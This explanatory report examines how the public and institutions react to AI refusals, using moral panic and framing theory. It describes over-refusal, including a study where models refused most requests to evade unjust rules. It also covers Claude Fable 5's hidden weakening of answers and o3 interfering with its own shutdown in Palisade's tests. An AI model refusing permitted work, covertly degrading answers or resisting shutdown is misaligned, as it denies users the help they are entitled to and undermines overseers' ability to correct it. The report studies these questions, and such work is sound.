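# How publics and institutions are likely to react to AI systems refusing orders

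## What counts as an AI system refusing an order

An AI system refuses an order when it openly does not carry out an instruction. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this routinely, mostly over requests that their makers regard as dangerous. Some users rephrase the request, while others complain in public. In 2026, one disagreement over what an AI company would allow became a dispute with the US government. Research on moral panics, news framing, blame and the spread of alarm can help predict such reactions, but forecasters first need to specify what people are reacting to, because "the AI said no" can describe several different events.

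Three cases from 2026 involve Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. A researcher asked for help drafting a grant proposal to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that would make it more transmissible and dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. That summer, people who asked the newly released Claude Fable 5 to interpret their lab results could also be blocked. The US Department of War did not get the full access to Claude it wanted because, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic objected to language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

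In each case, someone didn't get what they wanted from Claude. The block on the virus proposal worked as Anthropic intended, while the block on the lab results stopped a harmless question. The Pentagon didn't get what it wanted because of Anthropic's negotiating position, which would have stood whether or not the model itself had any objection.

### Where the "no" comes from

Refusals often come from the model's own trained judgement. Developers train a model to decline certain kinds of request, and the model then writes the refusal itself, usually with a reason. To classify these reasons, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They used another AI model to label the 3,200 replies, after checking its labels against human ones on a sample of 100. Among the replies that did not comply, 70% gave an ethical reason (the act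 is harmful, illegal or wrong), 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% said the model was unable to comply. The reasons varied a good deal by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

These figures describe only how refusals are worded. A refusal that cites ethics places responsibility on the person asking, and one that cites policy places it on the company, but the same training may produce both. Wording is also an unreliable guide to whether a model refused at all. Li and colleagues had to score each reply by what it did, regardless of any stated refusal, because models sometimes state a refusal and then do the task.

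A separate safety filter can stop a request whatever the main model would have done with it. The filter, which developers call a classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks for forbidden requests or harmful output. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier fires, the system hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked in this way, and an update in August cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, filters blocked 2% of requests outright and returned an error code. The researchers left those cases out of their scheme because the model had written nothing to classify.

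Provider restrictions are limits on use that the company sets in a contract or policy. The Pentagon's case is of this kind. A company can also enforce a restriction through software, and not always openly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 quietly weakened its answers when it detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed the limit only in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document, which described the intervention as "not visible to the user". After a day of angry posts from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. While the limit was hidden, it was not a refusal in the sense used here, because users still got an answer and had no way of knowing that it had been deliberately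 weakened.

Sometimes a system does not carry out an order because it cannot. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that does not make a sandwich because the fridge is empty. The line between "cannot" and "will not" may be less clear in language models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal workings of models when they declined for lack of knowledge and for safety. It found that both types of refusal share an internal commitment to refusing, and only afterwards take on the features of one type or the other. The result comes from single questions in a controlled test set, so it may not apply to long conversations.

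Resistance is different from all of these. A system resists when it acts to prevent people from stopping, correcting or replacing it. It can do this without anything like a wish to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points to persistence, which developers want because an agent that gives up at the first setback is no use on a long project. But an agent that is persistent enough treats a shutdown order as one more setback to get around.

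Overreach is another kind of failure, in which a system does more than the person asked, whereas a refusing system does less. For example, an assistant asked to tidy a mailbox might also delete the archive. People may call both disobedience, but the remedies conflict, since a developer who tries to prevent overreach by making a system more hesitant will probably get more refusals.

### Principled and accidental refusals

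A refusal is principled if it follows from values or rules that developers deliberately gave the system and if it fits the case at hand. The second condition is needed because a system can apply a rule exactly as trained and still apply it to the wrong case. A refusal is accidental if nobody intended the system to refuse in that case, whether the cause is a filter error, a misreading of the request, or a side effect of training.

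The virus proposal is a fairly clear example of a principled refusal. The lab results case is harder to classify. Anthropic knew that its broad filter would block many legitimate questions and accepted this, reasoning that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The company therefore expected many mistaken refusals, though it didn't want any particular one to happen. "Accidental" is still the better word for each of them, but a patient who learned that the company had planned for such errors might not be reassured by that description.

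Researchers call a pattern of mistakenly declining harmless requests "over-refusal". It tends to accompany safety training. In one test of 32 models, those that declined dangerous requests more reliably also tended to decline harmless ones more often, with a correlation of 0.89.

An outsider usually cannot tell which kind of refusal has occurred. The reply may cite ethics even though a crude association with a word in the prompt triggered the refusal. A filter may have blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Developers can sometimes check, but the user sees only a sentence or an error code.

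### A worked example: the refusals of Claude Opus 5.5

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models gamble, provides an unusually clear illustration. The study offered models a long series of choices between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble, varying the sure amount to find the point at which each model switched from one option to the other. Some choices were bare numbers, and others were short stories about subjects such as a pension fund or a new crop variety.

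One story cast the model as an AI system choosing between two sets of rules for its own supervision. Under "TightRein" it could make a fixed share of its decisions without human review, 14 in every 100 in one version. Under "FreeRein" it had an even chance of getting 80 in 100 or only 10, an average of 45. Claude Opus 5 chose TightRein at 14 in 100. It wrote that oversight catches errors a system cannot always detect from the inside, and that people should extend trust based on a track record. When TightRein guaranteed 34 in 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated FreeRein's average and chose FreeRein.

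Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the same line, refused so many of the questions that the researchers had to leave it out of their main analysis. It refused 70% of calls that used stories about an AI's own circumstances (its computing power, its energy budget, its autonomy) and 33% of calls that used stories about human affairs. When asked to choose on its own behalf in a game with meaningless tokens, it refused every time. Someone who saw only these numbers could easily conclude that Opus 5.5 refused on principle to bargain over its own power or freedom.

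The order of the options can also affect refusals. On the autonomy story, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first, although the rules on offer, the odds and the stakes were identical. Pooling the two versions in equal numbers gives a refusal rate of 45%, which could be misread as indecision about a hard question.

Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of calls on some gambles described only in numbers, and neither the size nor the spread of the payoffs explained which gambles drew refusals. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls on the same prompts, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused none of 18,150. Mikaelson and colleagues think the wording probably triggered the refusals, but they could not investigate further because the safety filter returns a refusal code without a reason.

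This is not proof. The subject seems to have made some difference, since the AI stories drew about twice as many refusals as the human ones, and a filter could be sensitive to certain phrases about AI resources in certain positions. But it is very hard to maintain that Opus 5.5 considered the question of its own autonomy and declined on principle, because an objection to the question should not depend on the order of two sentences. The researchers noticed the effect only because they asked the same question many times in both orders, and a user who asks once has nothing to compare the refusal with.

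### When following the rule is the mistake

A refusal can be wrong even when we know that the model declined because its training taught it not to help people break rules. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that do not in *Blind Refusal*. Most work on over-refusal uses requests that only sound bad, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, but the requests in this study did involve breaking a rule.

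The researchers had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule, involving 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords. In the control cases, the rule was just and fairly applied. In all the others, the authority had no standing, the rule was indefensible in itself, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, and any in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.

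Pattison and colleagues collected replies from eighteen model configurations in seven families. Another model sorted the replies into help, flat refusal and deflection, without being told which model had written each one. A deflection offers sympathy, general information or a referral to legal channels but leaves the user unable to do what they wanted help with. The study counts deflections as refusals.

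On that count the models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round a bad rule, out of 19,430 replies. They were not completely insensitive to the difference, since they helped with about a quarter of these requests and with only 4.2% of the control cases. Fear of giving out dangerous knowledge explains part of the pattern at most: among requests that needed no such knowledge, the models still refused 59.6%. Nor did they always miss the point. In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases the reply discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, and more than half of the refusals contained a discussion of this kind. (The true shares are probably lower, because human reviewers found that the judging model gave credit for such discussion too freely.)

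Grok-4 helped most often, but it was no better than the other models at distinguishing bad rules from good ones. It helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped least often, with 7.7% to 10.8% of the bad-rule requests.

The rate of moral error is surely below 75%. The study deliberately left out users who wanted help challenging a rule by legitimate means, so a model that sent a tenant to a housing lawyer was scored as refusing, though many people would call that decent advice. A model also cannot check whether the user's story is true. The 59.6% figure is safer to use, but it still includes some defensible caution. Refusing to help the censored journalist is still hard to justify. A model that does so is following its training but getting the case wrong, so its refusal fails the second half of the test for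 a principled refusal.

### What would make a refusal justified

Engineers of robots and autonomous agents have asked when a machine should refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that always obeys would be unsafe and not very useful, and they set conditions for refusing responsibly. The machine needs a way to detect when refusal is worth considering, because examining every command would slow it down. It must give reasons that justify the refusal. People must be able to override the refusal in at least some situations. Someone must also keep track of the security risks and the legal liability that passes to the person who forces the machine to comply.

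On this scheme, whether a user may override a refusal depends on the reason for it. Nobody can override a refusal when the act is impossible. A user may not override one that protects bystanders, because the bystanders have not consented to the risk. If the machine refuses in order to protect itself or merely to save time, the user may insist in an emergency. If it objects that the act is unethical, antisocial or illegal, the user may insist after a proper exchange of reasons, provided they understand the violation and accept liability for it.

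The scheme is a sketch and is inconsistent in places. It first presents a robot guide dog that won't walk its blind owner into the path of a car as a case where the owner should have no say, but its summary of the rules lets users override refusals that protect only themselves. Its treatment of ethical objections is odder. If an assistant declines to send phishing emails, the user could accept liability and make it send them, even though the victims have no more consented than a bystander has. Anthropic, by contrast, did not let the chikungunya researcher accept responsibility and carry on. It plans instead to vet biologists and give the ones it trusts wider access, so the company keeps control of the override. The Opus 5.5 refusals don't meet the requirement to give reasons.

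### Declining a task and resisting correction

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by those entitled to order them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied the word to a system that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent has an incentive to resist by default. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the idea in four parts. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigible goals more briefly, as goals that allow changes people request through designated channels.

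Corrigibility does not require a system to do every task a user sets it, because a user's instruction is not usually a designated channel for correcting the model. A model that openly declines to write phishing emails, then lets its developers retrain it until it would write them, is corrigible throughout. Completing every task does not make a model corrigible if it tampers with its own off switch. In a 2025 experiment, some models kept working past a warning that their next step would shut them down. People who disagree about how much obedience developers should build in can still agree that declining a task is different from interfering with shutdown.

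Researchers disagree about whether a model that declines to help with its own retraining, but does nothing to hinder it, is already less corrigible. Lying about the reason for a refusal more clearly counts against corrigibility. If a model tells its developers that a task is impossible when it could have done it, they lose information they would need to correct it. Fable 5's hidden limits misled users in a similar way, but they didn't make the model less corrigible towards Anthropic, because the company had built them and could remove them.

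### Who reacts

Users, the wider public and institutions respond to refusals with different evidence. Users see the refusal itself, usually once, with whatever explanation or error code comes with it, and they still have a task to finish. The wider public mostly sees someone else's account of a refusal, in a news story or an angry post, written after that person has decided what the refusal was about. Institutions, which include governments, regulators, courts and AI developers, can ask for records and commission repeated tests like those that exposed the order effect in Opus 5.5. They can also write rules or cancel contracts before anyone has run such a test. Some bodies belong to two of these groups, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when it encountered refusals as a user in its own work.

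## Moral panic theory and whether it fits AI

Most people will hear about AI refusals from newspapers and politicians, as most of Britain heard about the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who fought each other at English seaside resorts in the early 1960s. The sociologist Stanley Cohen noticed that the national reaction was far bigger than the fights. Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) became the standard account of the moral panic, a burst of public hostility toward a supposed threat to shared values that is out of proportion to the harm the threat does.

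### From broken deckchairs to a national threat

The original event, the fighting at Easter 1964, was minor. It broke only a few more deckchairs than usual, according to the teaching site Media Studies. Reports blamed the violence for a fall in seaside trade, but the miniature railway and the putting green gained customers in the same period. It was the coldest Easter in 80 years, and fewer people wanted to swim.

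*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) describes how Cohen thought a moral panic grows. Reporters exaggerate what happened and who did it, and predict that worse will follow unless somebody acts. Soon a single word, "Mod" or "Rocker", is enough to signal danger, and the young people have become folk devils, or recognisable villains. Cohen thought this happened without a conspiracy, because journalists look for events that disturb public order and explain them with ready-made ideas about what sort of person does such things and why.

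Moral entrepreneurs, who campaign to have a behaviour defined as wrong and controlled, then take up the cause alongside editors, bishops and politicians. Experts diagnose the problem, and police and courts start to see signs of it everywhere. Local trouble becomes a national issue that seems to need tougher measures, often a new law. On the coast, police who expected more violence began to use excessive force. Cohen also suspected that the label led some young people to behave like the gangs in the papers. Sociologists call this deviancy amplification, though it proved hard to show. Eventually the trouble disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse.

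The public in Cohen's account is less gullible than this outline suggests. The people he interviewed could accept the basic press images and doubt them at the same time. He thought the panic took hold because the Mods and Rockers had come to represent young people who rejected adult ideals in a newly affluent country, so the response was "as much to what they stood for as what they did". An AI refusal could easily take on this kind of meaning. A headline writer can make even a minor refusal, such as a filter blocking a question about a blood test, stand for machines that have stopped taking orders.

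### Five criteria, applied to refusals

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda replaced Cohen's sequence with a checklist, under which an episode is a moral panic if it shows concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. They also gave the media a smaller role, mostly as a channel for campaigners' claims.

Concern is heightened worry about how some group behaves, and researchers look for it in polls, news coverage and lobbying. AI in general attracts plenty of concern, but the loudest complaints about Claude's limits in 2026 came from people with a direct stake in them, such as Pentagon officials and the AI researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden restrictions.

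Hostility is a stronger condition, because it requires people to start treating those responsible as enemies of respectable society. The researchers were angry about Fable 5, but they had a specific grievance, and most of their anger could subside once Anthropic gave way.

Refusals fit the consensus criterion worst. Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* describes it as a broad and unified negative reaction. Critcher quotes a weaker version, which requires only a minimum of agreement within some segment of society. Refusals are unlikely to meet the stronger version, because some people think AI models refuse too much and others think they refuse too little. The same person may be glad that Claude blocked the chikungunya proposal and furious that it blocked a lab result. Agreement within one segment, such as defence officials, is much easier to imagine.

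Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought the concept of moral panic rested on disproportion, meaning that worry exceeds what the harm justifies. The signs they list include inflated or invented statistics and neglect of other things that do as much damage. American campaigners in the 1980s claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year, and attention to the issue fell after 1985 as journalists attacked the numbers. Statistics about AI refusals could be inflated in the same way. A campaigner could cite Claude Opus 5.5's high refusal rate on the autonomy story as proof that Claude won't discuss limits on its power. Anyone who knew how much that rate depended on the order of the options could show that the claim was inflated.

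The last criterion, volatility, means that panics erupt and subside quickly. The row over Fable 5's hidden limits did so within about a day. It ended quickly because Anthropic could change the product, whereas no Mod could have done anything similar to end the panic about Mods.

That ability also matters for a version of the theory specific to technologies, which the psychologist Amy Orben proposed in 2020 and called the Sisyphean cycle. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four stages. First, people come to see a new technology as the main cause of some worrying social change, and public figures turn the worry into a question of values. Politicians then respond by funding research. The researchers start without building on studies of earlier technologies. Finally, a new panic begins.

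AI refusals could make the research stage even less productive than Orben supposed. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within a few months of launch, so a funded study of its early refusals might well describe a system that no longer existed. But quick revision can also settle a complaint before politicians take it up, a remedy that parents who worried about television didn't have.

### Whether a machine can be a folk devil

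Cohen's definition of a moral panic can cover a machine, because the supposed threat can be a condition or an episode as well as a person. Critcher's examples of modern folk devils and panic issues include videos and internet sites as well as muggers and asylum seekers. The press has already portrayed chatbots as threats. Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* collects headlines from the months after ChatGPT's launch, including the Daily Star's "ATTACK OF THE PSYCHO CHATBOT" and one in Time about Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users.

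People usually want to punish the folk devil in a moral panic, but nobody can fine Claude or embarrass it into better behaviour. They can only demand that the company retrain or withdraw it. Hostility that starts with the machine will therefore tend to shift to its maker once people ask what to do about it. The Pentagon's dispute was with Anthropic from the start, because it concerned contract terms, so it is poor evidence of whether the public would treat a machine as a villain.

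AI refusals may also lack a villain. In *moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode defends the concept of moral panic against critics who test it by comparing society with victims trapped in a burning building. He answers that moral panics, unlike natural disasters, typically involve a folk devil. If people see a blocked lab result as a malfunction, their reaction should look more like the response to a faulty product. Moral panic theory has little to add unless they believe somebody intended the refusal. Outsiders usually cannot tell a principled refusal from an accidental one, so that belief may depend on how they first hear about it.

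Suspicion can also fall on the user. Most refusals in the experiment by Li and colleagues included an ethical reason, which implies that the user was doing something wrong. In a story about the chikungunya proposal, the researcher who wrote it is the obvious folk devil.

### Three objections

Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing how large the danger is. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), argues that nobody can judge due proportion scientifically. Proportion is even harder to judge for AI than for seaside fights, because researchers can count the damage from a fight but have no agreed figure for the chance that advanced AI systems will one day resist human control. Someone who thinks that chance is high will regard a great deal of alarm as proportionate. Sheldon Ungar raised a similar difficulty in 2001 about environmental and biological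 threats. As Critcher reports, Ungar thought that moral panic models suited local problems with apparent remedies, and that the newer anxieties were global, often came from the public itself, and had no definitive solution. Another sociologist, Sean Hier, replied that the two kinds of anxiety were more alike than Ungar allowed and that a society preoccupied with risk would produce more moral panics.

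Defenders of the moral panic concept think it can be used without an exact measure of danger. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* proposes studying both how people describe a threat and the conditions they are describing, so that researchers can test particular claims for exaggeration. This seems right for accidental refusals, because researchers can count how many harmless questions a filter blocks and compare the count with newspaper reports. It works less well when people fear a refusal as an early sign of resistance, because much of the evidence that would show whether they are overreacting does not exist yet. In those cases it is more honest to identify the specific claim that is false without calling the reaction a panic.

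Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton made a different objection in 1995. They argued that Cohen's model assumed a society that reacts as one, and that by the 1990s politics and the media had become too varied for that. People the press tried to cast as outsiders now had defenders and media of their own. Critcher replies that critics often generalise from single cases, and that the model was only meant as a starting point for analysis. He concedes that new media may make it harder to create folk devils, and wants more test cases.

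McRobbie and Thornton's objection seems stronger for AI than for most of the subjects sociologists have studied, because AI companies have press offices, unlike the Mods of 1964. Stuart Hall and colleagues, who studied the British panic over mugging in the 1970s, found that newspapers depended on officials to define what a story was about. When an AI refuses an order, the company can often define the story itself, as Anthropic did when it told the press about the requests it had blocked. Reactions to a refusal will probably look like an argument between organised sides, and Cohen's stages may come in the wrong order or stop halfway.

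The third objection is that the label lets people dismiss concerns, because "panic" implies that those who are worried are irrational. Cohen addressed this in the 2002 edition of his book, arguing that a problem can be exaggerated and still exist. That is a reasonable defence of the sociology, but it does little to stop a company from using the word against customers with a fair complaint about over-refusal.

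### Two tests that seem to disagree

Dubèl and colleagues looked for the beginnings of a moral panic about ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They collected 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and used software to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They also surveyed the same panel of adults repeatedly. After quality checks, 1,212 people remained in the first wave with questions about ChatGPT and 750 in the last. To link the two datasets, they weighted how often each person read each newspaper or news site by the amount and tone of that outlet's ChatGPT coverage in the previous four weeks.

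The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, and those who read more coverage learned of it sooner, but no panic followed. Coverage increased and then tailed off. Its overall tone hardly changed, while the share of negative sentences fell. On a seven-point scale from "ChatGPT will make society worse" to "better", the average answer was 3.58 at the start of the year, 3.32 in the spring and 3.59 in the autumn, so opinion was slightly negative throughout but did not worsen over the year. People who read more negative coverage did not become measurably more negative, and coverage did not change how large an effect on society they expected ChatGPT to have.

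A person's reading habits are a poor guide to which articles they read, and the panel was not a random sample of the Dutch population. The study also couldn't test whether the media drive moral panics, because there was no panic to examine.

Dubèl and colleagues suggest three reasons for the calm. ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers, whereas past panics mostly concerned vulnerable groups. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology less dramatically. The panic may also not have happened yet, since few children were using chatbots in 2023. The third possibility is a good reason not to treat the result as final. Critcher found that many past panics involved threats to children or from young people, and a refusal that left a child without help would fit that pattern far better than one that blocked a grant proposal.

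Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found much more moral feeling in American data. Their working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports four studies. The first found that US news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 contained about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and GMOs (genetically modified organisms). According to a co-author's summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the study covered 69,890 headlines, and the sharpest spike in moral language came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

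The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use and the sample, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral conviction. They said that they would object however great the benefits and small the risks, that the amount of use made no difference, and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. People who objected to one use also tended to object to others, and a single general attitude explained this pattern better than separate judgements about each use. When asked why they objected, people usually gave practical reasons.

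People can say in a survey that no evidence would change their mind without having to act on it. The fourth study partly addressed this concern. The researchers returned to participants 75 and 573 days after the earlier surveys and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralisation.

Still, "most opponents" is a share of opponents, who are themselves only a share of the public. If "most" means just over half, people with immovable objections make up at least 3% of Americans for the least unpopular use and 22% for the most unpopular one. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of four uses (AI art, AI companionship and legal AI). The exception appears to have been chatbots, which makes the finding harder to apply to refusals.

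Another American study seems to contradict the working paper, but the two address different questions. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) examined 589 people's judgements of 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable a use was, so risks and benefits evidently do matter. That explains why some uses are more acceptable than others, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues were explaining why some people object to nearly all of them. Someone who dislikes AI in general can still prefer an AI spell-checker to an AI judge.

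The Dutch and American results are compatible. An average can stay flat while a minority holds firm views, so the Dutch survey could easily have missed people like the American opponents. The Dutch articles also begin on 1 January 2023, after the spike in moral language that followed ChatGPT's launch. And a conviction that predicts behaviour 573 days later is less volatile than a panic. The two countries may also differ, which neither study can rule out.

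The evidence points to a lasting minority who moralise AI and a much calmer majority. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the working paper, said in August 2026 that the people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud they are and however much coverage they get. He was introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* Inzlicht is not a neutral observer. Two months earlier, he called AI "normal technology" when introducing another of her essays, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*.

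Neither the Dutch study nor the working paper covered refusals, but the 42% figure suggests that the people with the strongest moral objections to AI, who use it least, will mostly hear about refusals in the news. People who run into refusals themselves are more likely to be comfortable with AI and annoyed that it won't do the job. Both groups may be angry about the same refusal, but they seem unlikely to join a single campaign, because the first wants less AI and the second wants AI that refuses less.

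### A forecast from 2023

In May 2023, Grady and Castro published an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describing a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle". In their account, few people know about a technology at first, and fears are low. Campaigners, threatened industries, politicians and journalists then drive fears up to a "height of hysteria". Fears fall as the public gets used to the technology, and eventually society moves on. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, short of the peak, which implied that fears would rise further before falling. Enough time has passed to check that forecast. They also used the theory to argue that lawmakers should hold off on any new rules aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

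Grady and Castro supported their cycle with the histories of printed books, recorded sound and film, three technologies that society ended up embracing. The cycle does not account for technologies whose early critics were right. Some of the fears in their own cases seem silly, such as a Heidelberg physician's claim in 1927 that the jazz age caused tooth decay, but others had some substance. The American musicians' union feared that records would put its members out of work. It banned them from recording in 1942 and agreed to end the ban in return for royalties.

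The forecast has a mixed record. In the Netherlands, people got used to ChatGPT without much alarm, as Grady and Castro would have hoped, but the data did not show the initial climb to hysteria that they expected. In the United States, the fears had not clearly deflated three years later. Inzlicht was still describing conversations about AI as "fever-pitched" in June 2026. Grady and Castro could answer that the last two stages are still to come, since they gave no dates, but a forecast without dates is of little use to a lawmaker deciding what to do this year.

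Their confidence about the technology now looks misplaced. They criticised a US senator for saying that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and replied that it was only parroting what people had already written. The senator was wrong about how the model learned, but by 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about misuse in biology to launch Fable 5 with its broad filter. The panic cycle depends on the danger staying roughly the same while people get used to it. That condition failed for AI within three years, which is why some of the refusals that now annoy users exist.

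## How news reports frame a refusal

A reporter who writes that an AI system refused an order will usually suggest why, often without knowing more about the cause than the user did. The suggested cause matters because readers tend to infer from it what somebody should do. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined framing in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) as picking out some aspects of an event and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and how to remedy it. For example, American news reports during the Cold War might present a civil war abroad as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemn the rebels as godless aggressors, and offer American support for the other side as the remedy. A report can leave out some of these four parts, such as the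 remedy, which readers who accept the stated cause can often work out themselves.

### Five frames for one refusal

At least five frames are open to a journalist writing about an AI refusal.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The product doesn't do its job | A faulty filter or a training error | The maker was careless | Repair, better testing, compensation |
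| Revolt | People are losing control of a machine | The system's own goals, such as staying switched on | The machine is a menace and its makers are reckless | Guaranteed off switches, limits on development, research on control |
| Conscience | Somebody asked for something wrong | Values that developers gave the system | The refusal was right and the person asking was at fault | Protect the system's ability to decline, and look into the request |
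| Political bias | The system takes sides | The politics of its makers or its training data | The refusal was unfair to one side | Neutrality rules, or a different supplier |
| Corporate veto | A private company decides what its customers may do | The company's terms and interests | The company has no right to decide this | Compel access, or let lawmakers set the limits |

Reporters could use any of these frames for Anthropic's block on the chikungunya proposal. One might describe an oversensitive filter that got in the way of research, or a company that appointed itself judge of which experiments scientists may plan. Another might write that Claude declined to help make a weapon. Readers will want Claude to refuse less if they read about the filter and to keep refusing if they read about the weapon.

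The malfunction frame suits accidental refusals, the conscience frame principled ones, and the corporate veto frame restrictions set by the provider. The revolt frame suits resistance but describes ordinary refusals poorly. Critics can allege political bias in almost anything, including a contract term, as they did when they called Anthropic "woke" during its dispute with the Pentagon.

When a news report frames a refusal wrongly, people may propose remedies that don't address its cause. If a newspaper had presented Claude Opus 5.5's refusals on the autonomy story as a revolt, politicians might have demanded tighter limits on the model's autonomy. Those limits would not have changed the safety filter behind the refusals, which was probably reacting to the order of two sentences.

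Some people argue openly for a frame because they want a particular remedy. In February 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group, attacked a Wall Street Journal article about an AI agent that had "bullied" an engineer who rejected its code. The group argued that reporters were passing on the interpretations of safety researchers who had an interest in finding danger, and it wanted to rename AI safety research "software liability research". That name applies the malfunction frame and implies a remedy, since societies usually deal with faulty products through liability law. But the group also had to ask whether the engineer was part of an experiment and whether the agent had acted on instructions, so it had chosen its frame before it knew what had happened, as it accused the journalists of doing.

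### Coverage of the o3 shutdown test

In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow it, and in 79 of 100 runs when not told to. Much of the coverage called this a refusal, although it was resistance by the definitions used in this report.

Readers needed both numbers. The 7 runs show disobedience in the ordinary sense, because o3 had been told to let the shutdown happen. The 79 show what it usually did without that instruction. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025), the trade outlet's story, gave both numbers, along with figures for other companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* gave only the 7. So did *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself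 from being shut off*, from the conservative outlet The Blaze, although it mentioned that interference became more common without the instruction.

In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, Rosenblatt (2025), the head of a technology company, mentioned the 79 runs before the 7%. AllSides, a site that rates media bias, reproduces the opening that shows this order. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry, *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, included no rates.

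People can easily remember a large number and forget the condition attached to it. *Artificial Intelligence Model Refuses To Listen to Humans*, an article on the art and culture site My Modern Met, quoted the instruction to allow shutdown and followed it directly with the 79% figure, which came from runs without that instruction. A reader would conclude that o3 disobeyed a plain order four times out of five, about eleven times the true rate.

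All six reports used verbs of will. Live Science's headline ended "and it refused", and the article described the models as "less cooperative". TechRepublic's writer chose "defy" and "refuses", and The Blaze's reporter calculated a "defiance rate". Rosenblatt wrote that o3 "disobeyed". My Modern Met's title has "refuses", and even the OECD's entry, the driest of the six, has "defies" in its title. (The Blaze's headline literally accuses OpenAI of sabotage, but the article is about the model, so this is probably loose use of the company's name and not an attempt to blame the company.)

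Other reports explicitly framed the behaviour as a revolt. The Independent's *AI revolt* attributed it to "self-preservation", and TRT World's *AI gone rogue?* (2025) asked whether AI had begun revolting. The New American's *AI Is Already Rebelling* retold Rosenblatt's article under the subheading "Rebellious AI Models".

This language also comes from within the AI field. Palisade itself wrote that the models "sabotaged" the shutdown script. In the newsletter *Import AI 414*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) wrote that some OpenAI models "really don't want to be shutdown". Such language was still in use in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which seven models acted to save another model from shutdown. It quoted the researchers' statement that the models "defied their instructions". The article then covered earlier research by Anthropic under the heading "Mounting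 evidence of rogue AI".

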